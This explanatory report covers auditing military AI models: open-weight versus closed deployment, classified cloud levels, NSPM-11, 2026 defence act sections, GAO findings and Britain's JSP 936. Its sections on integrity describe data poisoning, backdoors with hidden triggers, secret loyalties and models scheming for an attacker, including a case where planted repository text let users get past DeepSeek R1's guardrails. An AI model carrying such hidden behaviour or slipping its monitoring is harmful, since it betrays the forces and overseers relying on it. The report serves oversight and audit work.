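# Auditing military AI models and the security risks of open-weight models in sensitive settings

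## What it means to audit a military AI model

An audit of an AI model produces evidence about the model's identity, behaviour, changes and use that someone other than the developer can check. Armed forces need this evidence because they now run large commercial models, like those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, on classified networks. In May 2026 the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon) announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on its classified networks. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had already listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of its model. An analyst or commander who relies on such a model takes a good deal on trust, and how much depends on where the model runs and who holds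 the file that contains it.

### Weights and openness

That file contains the model's weights, the numbers that together determine how it behaves. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, explains that developers arrive at these numbers by training the model on many examples. A large model has tens of billions of weights or more. Training is the expensive part, and once it is over, anyone with the weights, a fairly small program to run them and enough hardware has a working copy of the model.

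A closed model's weights stay under the developer's control, even when the model serves a government network. Customers use it through a web page or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another), and they see only their inputs and the model's outputs. An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded, run and modified by anyone. "Open-source" is a stricter term. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that in science and software it traditionally means public code, data and methods, whereas many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch.

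Officials don't always distinguish open-weight models from open-source ones. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described some of the new suppliers as "open source" in remarks reported in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). An auditor cannot tell from that term alone whether the training data comes with the weights.

A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. NTIA notes that distribution sites can remove the file, but people who have already downloaded it can keep sharing it, and the developer can no longer control or see what they do with it. This is an obvious advantage for a military, since no supplier can withdraw the model in the middle of an operation. The drawback is that a developer who later finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot fix the copies already in use.

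Those who hold a model's weights routinely alter them. They may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new material such as a service's own manuals, or quantise it, which means storing the weights with fewer bits so that it fits smaller hardware. For example, 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Either change produces a new set of weights, and the model may then behave somewhat differently. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and they warn that standard evaluations often miss such changes. An audit therefore covers only one particular set of weights, and a model that a unit fine-tunes afterwards is, strictly speaking, unaudited.

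### Why nobody can review a model line by line

Suppose a conventional program sorts vehicles in satellite images, and a programmer has slipped in a rule that ignores any vehicle with a certain marking. A reviewer who reads the source code will find the rule and can ask why it is there. A trained model that ignores the same vehicles has no such rule in its code, which is mostly multiplications and additions and is the same whether the model is sound or compromised. The behaviour exists only as a pattern across billions of unlabelled numbers.

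In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define integrity as an AI system's freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour. An attacker can violate it without touching the finished model through data poisoning, which means planting material in training data to change what the model learns. They write that existing tools can flag a change to code, but poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace in the finished system. They describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

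Poisoning can give a model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input or condition, called the trigger. A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency to advance one party's interests across many situations, without a trigger.

These threats vary in how hard they are to detect and how speculative they are. Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary performance tests to catch an attack that only makes a model less capable, and standard evaluations to catch a systematic political slant. They regard backdoors as already feasible, and a tester who never finds the trigger will see a normal model. On sophisticated secret loyalties, they judged in 2026 that current models lacked the awareness and agency to scheme on an attacker's behalf, but might acquire them in the near future. The technology is changing quickly, so an auditor would be unwise to rely on that judgement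 for long.

### Air gaps and Impact Levels

Classified networks keep outsiders away from secrets, but that does not protect against a bad model. The best-known form of isolation is the air gap. The Election Assistance Commission's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2017) uses a strict definition from a US glossary for national security systems, under which two systems are air-gapped if they have no physical connection and people move data between them only by hand. In discussions of military AI, the term usually means more loosely that a system has no physical or logical link to the public internet. The looser sense is more accurate here because a classified network is itself large and connects many machines and users.

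The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level, based on the type of information a service holds and the harm that its loss or corruption would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the rules. Its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) lists Levels 2, 4 and 5 for unclassified information of rising sensitivity, and Level 6 for classified information up to Secret. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, a Level 6 provider must use dedicated infrastructure in facilities fit for classified work, and the whole environment connects only to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret material. Tenants from outside the federal government must be on physically separate machines, but virtual separation is enough between defence or federal tenants. US citizens with security clearances operate Microsoft's own Level 6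 service.

Impact Level 7 is less clearly defined. The War Department lists it with Level 6 in its announcement of the May agreements, but DISA's January 2025 guide doesn't include it and refers readers to other department policies for missions classified above Secret. Breaking Defense calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems".

Authorisation at either level does not certify a model. At Level 6, it confirms that a cloud provider meets the requirements for hosting Secret data, but a model with a backdoor could run on a fully compliant cloud. Isolation also affects who can audit a model. A supplier with no cleared staff inside the network cannot observe its model there in real time, and an outside auditor needs a clearance before testing it.

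### Three ways to run a model

Militaries run models in three main arrangements, which differ in who holds power over the weights.

| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who can change them | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's government cloud | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier; the military can stop using the service |
| Supplier's model on a classified network | The supplier, in its own copy; the network's operators only if the contract and any encryption allow it | The supplier, by delivering new versions that the network's operators install | The military and whoever runs its servers; whether the supplier can is in dispute |
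| Weights on state-owned hardware | The military | The military | The military |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is the clearest public description of the cloud arrangement. The company says it deploys its models only in the cloud and not on edge devices, meaning computers in the field such as those aboard a drone. It says it runs the "safety stack" itself, including classifiers (programs that screen for forbidden uses) that it can update, and keeps cleared engineers and safety researchers involved. OpenAI was a party to the deal and wrote this about two months before the May agreements, so the document shows what the company says it negotiated in February but is weaker evidence of what now runs at Levels 6 and 7.

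An auditor should pay particular attention to updates. If the supplier changes a classifier overnight, the service can behave differently even though the weights are the same. DISA's general rules for cloud services likewise make the provider of a finished application responsible for securing everything from the physical network up to the application, while the military is responsible for its data, its user accounts and whatever settings it can reach.

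Anthropic's Claude is the main example of a supplier's model on a classified network. Breaking Defense reports that it arrived there as part of the Maven toolkit from Palantir, a defence software contractor. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed the model, the company has no visibility into it, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). It added that the Pentagon can test models before deployment. The court nonetheless accepted in September that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might manipulate Claude's design, as the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) records. The two positions may be compatible, because a supplier with no control over the copy already on the network can still decide what goes into the next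 one.

If the model runs on a commercial classified cloud, the cloud company is a third party in this arrangement. It controls the physical servers, so a complete account of who can disable the model has to include it.

When a military runs a model on computers its government owns and operates, it holds the file containing the model's weights. It may have downloaded an open-weight model or obtained a closed one by contract, though closed models are hard to get this way. In *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, the Washington think tank CSIS judged closed-model developers unlikely to give up their weights so that other contractors could modify and maintain them. It listed as a key advantage of open models that the Pentagon can run them locally, possibly without having to certify an outside developer. CSIS wrote before 2025 and called its evidence preliminary, but it is still true,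 legally and physically, that whoever holds the file can inspect the model, retrain it and turn it off. Under DISA's rules for on-premises systems, the military must also do all the security work, protecting every layer down to the physical machines.

### Four questions for an auditor

An auditor of a military AI model has to establish whether it is the model its supplier says it is, what it does (including in conditions its testers did not foresee), who can change or disable it, and what people have used it for. Each government's rules set how much it demands on each point. In the United States, those rules include the presidential memorandum NSPM-11.

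Confirming a model's identity does not show how it will behave, though people often confuse the two. A file fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the string. A developer might unknowingly train a model on data that an outsider has poisoned to create a backdoor, then publish the weights with their fingerprint. If a defence ministry downloads the file and computes the same fingerprint, it can be practically certain that it has the developer's file, but that file still contains the backdoor.

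A model's fingerprint can also change when its behaviour barely does. If the ministry's engineers quantise the model to fit a smaller machine, the fingerprint changes completely, even though the model may answer nearly every question as it did before.

A fingerprint is also useful only to someone who has the model file. Customers who use a model through a supplier's cloud do not have the file, so they must either trust the supplier about which model is running or ask for attestation, a signed report from the hardware that lists the software and model files it has loaded.

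The record of a model's use consists mainly of logs showing who asked what, which version of the model answered, and what it produced. OpenAI says its cloud deployment lets it independently verify that nobody crosses the limits in its contract. Anthropic says it can see nothing after deployment. NTIA observes that running open weights on local machines further reduces the capacity to monitor use and misuse, because no data needs to go back to the developer. This arrangement gives a military the most control over its model, but it also leaves outsiders with the least independent knowledge of how the military uses it. Outsiders can check how a model is used on state-owned hardware only if the military keeps full logs and agrees to show them.

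### How deep an auditor can look

How much an auditor can learn about a model's behaviour depends heavily on their access to it. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. This is enough, for example, to measure accuracy on a set of intelligence summaries or to see which requests the model refuses. But it is a weak way to search for a backdoor, because any test covers a tiny part of the possible inputs and the trigger could be anywhere in the rest.

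White-box access lets the auditor examine the weights and internal computations as well. An auditor can compare what happens inside the model on two similar inputs, look for patterns that accompany suspicious answers, or retrain a copy and watch what changes. CSIS calls access to weights "often crucial" for diagnosing failures and evaluating reliability in detail. But the auditor sees unlabelled numbers rather than readable code, and still has to infer what they do.

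Having a model's weights does not give an auditor access to its training data or process. With that access, the auditor can search the data for planted material, trace where it came from and check who could have altered it. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep auditable records of their training data and its origins, and tamper-proof logs of their own systems. Without such records, an auditor who finds something odd in a model has little way to tell an accident of training from an attack.

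A military that downloads an open-weight model gets white-box access immediately but often has no access to the training data. A customer using a model through a supplier's cloud starts with black-box access and has to negotiate for anything deeper. Only the developer has full access by default, and the developer's claims are what the audit is supposed to check. Researchers have begun to test how much difference each kind of access makes by giving auditors models with hidden aims.

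Banerjee and Aarne consider model auditing significantly underdeveloped, along with the other defences they survey. One of those defences, which they call AI control, is based on the assumption that people may never be certain of a model's integrity. It uses real-time monitoring to detect and block harmful behaviour. On an isolated network, the military or suppliers with cleared staff inside must do that monitoring.

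## What United States rules require

American rules on military AI come from the President, Congress and the Pentagon's leadership. President Trump signed the broadest of them, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on 5 June 2026, a month after the Pentagon announced its agreements to run commercial models on classified networks. Congress had already included three sections on AI security and assessment in the annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The Pentagon's own principles date from 2020. The rules set many goals that an auditor would recognise, such as control, integrity and monitoring, but leave most of the tests for meeting them to later documents, with deadlines from June 2026 to January 2028.

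### Speed and control in NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that develops or uses national security systems. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The text supports this description. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and requires agencies to make the most advanced frontier models (the most capable that developers offer) broadly available to national security staff "without delay". It also gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in new models from several suppliers and give their staff what the public already had.

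Speed is not the memo's only aim. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that it also tries to harden AI systems against foreign theft and manipulation. Agencies must ensure that whatever they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the memo defines all four words:

- Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
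- Robustness is its ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed.

These definitions are sensible, but an auditor would struggle to fail a system on them. They set no error rate and no time limit for an operator to correct a fault. They also leave open who must be able to steer the model. A supplier can change a model's internal behaviour by retraining it, whereas a military customer of a cloud service can usually change only the model's instructions and input data. Almost every commercial model is steerable if the supplier's ability counts. If the military must have that ability,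 a closed model in a supplier's cloud will have trouble qualifying, while an open-weight model on state-owned hardware will qualify fairly easily.

The definition of controllability includes monitoring, so a unit that can shut a model down but keeps no record of its output does not meet it. Somebody must keep the logs, read them and have the authority to act on what they find.

The memo's timetable also allowed for up to four months in which agencies had to adopt models quickly without common methods for checking them. The duty to field models without delay applied from 5 June, but the Pentagon (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. The memo calls for an AI test range for national security uses, but only as part of a roadmap and if Congress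 funds it.

The memo requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year, for purposes such as urgent operations or testing, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. One unapproved change to a model would probably not amount to a repeated pattern, so termination is better suited to a supplier that openly refuses the government's terms than to one that makes a technical mistake. The memo creates no rights that anyone, including outsiders, can enforce against the government in court.

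The memo defines "AI incident response" broadly, covering preparing for, detecting and recovering from degraded performance or lost data, whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction. None of its other public provisions uses the term, though a classified annex, due within 90 days of the memo, may do so.

### The rule against outside control

The provision that matters most to an auditor requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. When Trump signed the memo, the Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic over issues that included the company's control over its own model.

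It is unclear what a supplier may do with approval. The memo seems to allow approval only for modifications, so a supplier could change a model with permission but could never hold an off switch. A White House statement, quoted in *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026), is looser. It requires that no entity can "disable, degrade, or modify" such a system "without prior approval". Under that wording, a supplier could keep an off switch as long as it needed consent to use it. The difference matters for cloud services, because whoever runs the servers can always turn them off.

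The rule also forbids a capability but lets agencies rely on a contract to remove it. A clause can prohibit and penalize shutting a model down, but the supplier will still be able to do it. An auditor who accepts clauses as proof only has to read the contract. A commander would presumably want more than that during an operation. The stricter interpretation, that the supplier must be unable to shut the model down, translates into a fairly concrete set of checks.

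| What outsiders must not be able to do | Evidence an auditor could collect | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent use | A trial in which staff cut every link to the supplier, restart the system and confirm that it works; a list of licences, accounts and encryption keys, with holders and expiry dates | Whether a model that refuses a lawful request counts as prevented use |
| Disable or degrade | A list of everyone with administrator access, including the cloud company's staff; a fixed set of test questions, run at intervals and after every update | Faults that the test questions do not bring out |
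| Materially modify without approval | Fingerprints of the weights, surrounding software and settings; a signed approval for each version; attestation that the approved version is running | Which changes are "material" |

The first row includes a restart because some software checks its licence or fetches a key only when it starts up. A system that runs for a day after staff disconnect it may still fail after a power cut. The trial should also last as long as the military expects to work without the supplier.

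Degradation is harder to see than a shutdown, so an auditor needs earlier test results for comparison. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 940 of 1,000 test questions in June and to 870 of the same questions in July. The supplier may have swapped in a cheaper version or tightened a classifier that blocks requests, or the network's own engineers may have quantised the model too aggressively. The scores alone don't identify the cause, but they give the auditor good grounds to demand the change records.

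The memo does not define a material modification, and fingerprints cannot show whether a change is material, since even harmless quantisation changes them. A supplier can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each user's request. The model may then behave very differently even though its weights are the same. An agency therefore needs to fingerprint everything that shapes the output and decide in advance how large a shift in test results will count as material.

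So far these checks mostly concern suppliers. The rule also covers adversaries, and that part is much harder to satisfy. A planted backdoor violates the rule because it lets anyone who knows the trigger degrade the system, and ordinary testing cannot rule one out. Read literally, the rule requires proof that the model has no backdoor, which nobody can currently provide. A workable version would require a serious search for backdoors, records of where the model and its training data came from, and monitoring during use in case the search missed something.

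None of the main ways of running a model automatically satisfies the whole rule. OpenAI's cloud deployment could meet the requirement on modification if the government approves each material update, but under the stricter reading, the company's ability to stop the service remains a problem. A developer may have no access to its model on a classified network, but a cloud company may still control the servers. Running the weights on government-owned hardware removes almost all of the supplier's control, but it doesn't protect against an adversary who poisoned the training data before the military downloaded the model.

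### Three sections of the defence act

Congress had treated the subject mainly as a cybersecurity matter. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the security and governance of AI. The policy must deal with threats that older cybersecurity rules were not written to address, including tampering with models, supply chain attacks, theft of a model's abilities through repeated queries, and model files that run hostile code when someone opens them. It must also set standards for "governance, testing, auditing, and monitoring" that protect systems against corruption and unauthorised manipulation. Neither NSPM-11 nor the other two sections use the word "auditing".

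Section 1512 also required a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026 on how well the Pentagon's existing practices work. The report has to cover both authorised and unauthorised AI software, and to assess models from companies based or operating in foreign countries of concern. Section 1532 of the same act bans some of these models. Including unauthorised software is useful because an audit programme that examines only approved models will miss whatever staff have installed themselves.

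*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for contractors and then add it to its contract rules. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Its requirements must be proportionate to the risk that someone steals or tampers with a system, and the most capable systems should get protection similar to that of national security systems.

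The section defines what contractors must protect unusually broadly, covering model weights, source code, training methods, training data and the software used to evaluate whether a model is trustworthy. An auditor would want to see all of these. But the section only requires contractors to secure them and gives the government no new right to inspect them, so a contractor could fully protect its training data and still decline to show it to the Pentagon.

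The contract duties in section 1513 apply to entities that have an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host AI. If a unit downloads an open-weight model from a developer with no such agreement, the developer has no duties to the Pentagon under that section. A contractor that hosts the model would have duties, but it could not give an account of training it did not do.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) created a team, drawn from across the department and led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), to write a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and requirements for documenting how developers built a model. The documentation requirements could give auditors some of the access to training records that section 1513 does not. The team may also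 accept assessments by other agencies, which would avoid repeated work if those agencies tested the same version under similar conditions.

The law requires assessment only for "major" systems. A major system must have at least 500 users a year in the department, support military or departmental functions, and be connected to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A targeting aid that 40 specialists use would therefore not require assessment, however serious its errors. The team can still set guidelines for such a tool based on the risk of its use, but the law does not require anyone to assess it by a fixed date.

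The main deadlines in the memo and the act interlock:

| Due date | What is due | Source | Who receives or reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Assessment team in place | Section 1533 | Defence committees, by briefing |
| 16 June 2026 | Department-wide AI security policy | Section 1512 | No recipient named |
| 16 June 2026 | Progress update on the contractor framework | Section 1513 | Defence committees |
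| 31 August 2026 | Report on current security practices | Section 1512 | Armed services committees |
| 3 September 2026 | Governance policy for AI in national security systems | NSPM-11 | Issued by the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office |
| 3 October 2026 | Baseline security practices and standard test methods | NSPM-11 | White House officials, before any publication |
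| 1 June 2027 | Standard assessment framework | Section 1533 | Defence committees, by briefing |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessment of all major systems | Section 1533 | Defence committees, by briefing |

Section 1513 sets a date for the progress update but not for the contractor framework itself. The public cannot easily tell whether officials have met many of the other deadlines. The act requires reports and briefings to congressional committees but not public versions. Under NSPM-11, the October test methods go to the White House for review, at whatever classification level is appropriate, before publication "where appropriate". An agency could deliver on time and publish nothing, so the lack of a public document is weak evidence of a missed deadline. If the standard that American auditors apply is not published, a supplier or an allied government may have to work without seeing it.

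### Putting the rules into contracts

A rule about suppliers takes effect mostly through government contracts. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memo's security practices and test methods to affect how national security agencies buy AI. The most useful contract terms for an auditor would include advance notice of updates, a right to test each version before it goes live, access to change records, and a right to keep running an approved version during a dispute.

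According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon's principal director for defence pricing, contracting and acquisition policy sent acquisition leaders a memo with buying guidance in October 2026 to support Trump's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" directives. The White House budget office's memorandum M-26-04 applies the same two principles to federal purchases of language models. Both principles concern the content of a model's answers. A supplier could fully meet them and still be able to switch the model off, and a backdoored model could pass a neutrality test as long as the trigger did not appear in the test.

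Senate bill S. 5601 proposes a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents and a 90-day recertification requirement. An auditor can check the 72-hour limit by comparing the time of the first alert in the logs with the time of the notice, but the limit would work only with a clear definition of an incident. NSPM-11's definition of incident response is broad enough to cover any unintentional loss of performance, and a supplier that reported every such loss could make serious incidents hard to spot.

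The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined AI buying at the Pentagon and three other agencies. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommended that all four require officials to collect lessons from these purchases systematically and share them, and all four agreed. Until they do, a programme that negotiates good access to a supplier's change records has no assured way of passing the contract wording on to the next programme.

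### What the Government Accountability Office found

*Artificial Intelligence*, a different GAO review published on 14 October 2026, provides evidence of how Pentagon programmes handle such goals in practice. It examines the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme, which predates both the NDAA provisions and NSPM-11. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, in 2021 added six tenets to guide their use, and in 2022 drew up a plan with 64 lines of effort. The tenets emphasise oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things, so they overlap a good deal with the newer rules.

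GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, such as military services and defence agencies, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence). The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, and the project summaries were current as of March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

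The answers were mixed:

| Question | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Did the project's requirements align with the Responsible AI tenets? | Four reported no requirements that did |
| Will someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Had the component set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in its guidance? | Nine had |
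| Had it taken steps to set up oversight activities? | Seven had |

Any serious test of a target-recognition system should reveal risks, and a team that has found some can begin to deal with them, so the six projects with identified risks are not necessarily the bad ones. The four with no reported risks may have been safer, or their teams may not have looked hard enough, and the count is not enough to tell which.

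The answers on monitoring are more troubling, because NSPM-11 defines a controllable system as one whose operation and outcomes someone can monitor. Three of the ten respondents did not know whether anyone would do so continuously once their system was in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) notes that some of the projects were at an early stage, so these offices may not have decided yet. But monitoring is hard to add late, particularly on an isolated network, because a system built without proper logs has to be altered before anyone can audit its use.

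GAO cautioned that the survey's ten selected cases cannot show how common these problems are across the department. The department had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026 and believed the true number was higher. The survey's answers came from officials describing their own projects. They also predate the agreements of May 2026, so they don't show how the Pentagon is checking the large commercial models now on its classified networks. The survey still offers a rare look at how programmes treated an earlier set of goals that had no firm test.

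The tenets had little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told the reporter that they were in a memo rather than a department instruction, although the people building these tools understood them to be important. The Responsible AI Working Council, which was supposed to help programmes apply the tenets, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials explain in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI. Four of the ten components told GAO that closer collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. The council has since resumed, but GAO found that it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet.

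Understaffing is probably the most serious reason to doubt that the new rules will produce real audits. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in a 2022 plan remained incomplete. The division belongs to the CDAO's office, and section 1533 puts the CDAO in charge of the new assessment team. The team draws members from across the department, so the division's vacancies won't necessarily stop it from working. Still, the office that has struggled to finish the 2022 plan must also write a standard framework by June 2027.

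The CDAO may also lack independence, because it is responsible both for getting AI developed and deployed throughout the department and for overseeing its responsible use. An office with targets for adoption may be reluctant to report that a popular system has failed an assessment. The CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025 and now reports to the official in charge of research and engineering. Section 1533 provides some outside scrutiny through briefings to Congress, but it does not require an assessor from outside the department.

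The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing. A GAO representative told KJZZ that the Pentagon had carried out neither by 22 October. That was only eight days after publication, so it is weak evidence of whether the department will act.

### Too slow or too vague

Officials who favour speed see rules of this kind as a danger in themselves. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January 2026, according to KJZZ, that moving too slowly on military AI endangers the country more than "imperfect alignment" does, and he called staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years unacceptable. He has a reasonable case, because developers release new models every few months, and a year-long assessment would approve a model that its developer had already replaced. If an adversary fields a better system in the meantime,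 the delay does military harm that will not appear in any audit report. Congress accepted part of this argument in section 1513, which requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slower development when it sets security requirements for contractors.

Evidence that the present rules have caused such delays is harder to find. The Pentagon announced its agreements for classified networks before any of the deadlines in the table above. The delays that GAO documented were in oversight, where posts were empty and meetings did not take place.

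The Pentagon itself argued that Responsible AI would speed adoption, because people use tools they have reason to trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". This argument is plausible for testing, since a commander gains nothing from a target-recognition system that fails in fog. It is less convincing as a defense of every item of paperwork, and defenders of the rules should be willing to say which checks can wait until after a model is in use. For instance, monitoring could partly replace long tests before deployment, but only where someone is actually doing the monitoring.

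Other critics think the rules are too weak. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote on 21 September 2026 of their "growing concern" that agencies had put rapid adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, raised a similar concern at a hearing in May 2025, when he said that the Pentagon has plenty of principals but often too little clarity about who is responsible for what.

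On the text alone, the complaint about vagueness is the stronger of the two. NSPM-11 requires control but sets no threshold for it, and bars material modifications without defining "material", so two honest auditors could examine the same system and reach opposite conclusions. The memo does delegate the detail to test methods and security practices, and section 1533 requires performance standards and test procedures, so later documents could fix much of this. They would need to state which tests a model must pass, how often the tests must be repeated, which changes trigger a new assessment, and who can order a failing system out of service. A framework with those four things could also answer Hegseth's objection, because a supplier that knows the tests in advance can prepare for them while still training the model.

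## Britain's directive on dependable AI and France's agreement with Mistral

Britain has had a department-wide directive on military AI since 2024, while American officials have until June 2027 to finish their standard assessment framework. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, sets out the evidence staff must gather before and after deploying an AI system. It applies to any supplier and any type of model. France's agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company, instead determines which company's models the armed forces will use and roughly where they will run.

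### Whom JSP 936 binds

The directive, now in version 1.1, applies to all ministry staff at every phase of a system's life, from early research to disposal. It affects suppliers through the contracts that ministry teams write. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. This distinction matters to auditors because some of the provisions most important to an audit are only recommendations.

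The directive covers target recognition, planning tools and language models used in human resources. It excludes public search engines, predictive text on phones, and common office tools whose output carries little risk. A program that summarises documents resembles an office tool, so whether it is exempt depends on how people use the summaries. A team summarising canteen feedback could probably claim the exemption, but a team summarising intelligence could not, since the directive warns that plausible but wrong output from a language model may mislead people into poor decisions.

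The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. A team that cannot meet a requirement may "tailor" it, but must then assess and manage the extra risk. A missing record is therefore not automatically a breach, but an auditor should ask for the risk assessment that justifies it.

### Who signs off

Each use of AI gets one of five risk ratings, which combine the likelihood of harm with its severity. The rating determines who has to approve the project.

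| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or organisation responsible for the project, which may delegate the decision |

The rating reflects residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. A team that is too optimistic about its safeguards can therefore get a lower rating and a more junior approver. Suppose a team rates its summariser "moderate" because analysts will check every summary against the original report. If the analysts stop checking after a busy month, the rating is no longer accurate. An auditor should test the safeguards before accepting the rating.

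Each major organisation in the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have nominated such an officer and specifies that these officers do not develop, test or certify systems. The yearly statements are evidence that an organisation has procedures, but an auditor would still need someone else's test results to learn anything about a particular model. For large or ethically risky projects, the directive recommends an independent ethics assurance mechanism, but it doesn't require an auditor from outside the ministry.

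### What teams must record

The directive does not prescribe one development process, but it attaches duties to each stage:

| Stage | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | An ethical risk assessment; plans showing how the team will meet the ministry's ethical principles | Version-controlled plans that cover tools, monitoring and changes |
| Requirements | An analysis of the hazards AI introduces; a clear description of the operating context | A statement of how tests will demonstrate each requirement |
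| Design | A design traceable to the requirements; a justification for every software library used | Reasons for technical choices, such as training settings |
| Data | Separate data for training, testing and verification; a record of where data came from | Verification data collected separately from training data |
| Model | Enough information for others to understand the risks of using, reusing or developing the model | Assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses within that information; measures of uncertainty that users can understand |
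| Testing | Results across the intended operating conditions, at their edges and outside them; new tests after updates | Figures showing how much of the operating context the tests covered |
| Use | Monitoring of performance and of the operating environment; procedures for controlling modifications | Consideration of AI risks in wider operating procedures |

The directive requires teams to analyse reasonable threats to a system's security and recommends that they include the supply chain and the development environment. Teams must consider data poisoning and misleading inputs, add safeguards, and report every remaining known vulnerability to the risk owner, the person who formally accepts the system's risks. For safety, they must begin risk assessments early and provide enough evidence for the ministry's existing safety management system.

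These duties are broad, but they set no threshold that a system must meet. The directive states that it does not provide a scale of dependability, and it requires confidence "commensurate with the reliance" placed on a system. That is reasonable for a document covering both payroll software and drones, but it means two risk owners could look at the same error rate and decide differently.

The directive accepts that people may be unable to explain an individual decision by a trained model, and relies on testing to establish the overall level of risk. This testing catches ordinary errors but can easily miss a backdoor. The directive also requires analysis of poisoning but sets no method for finding its effects in a finished model.

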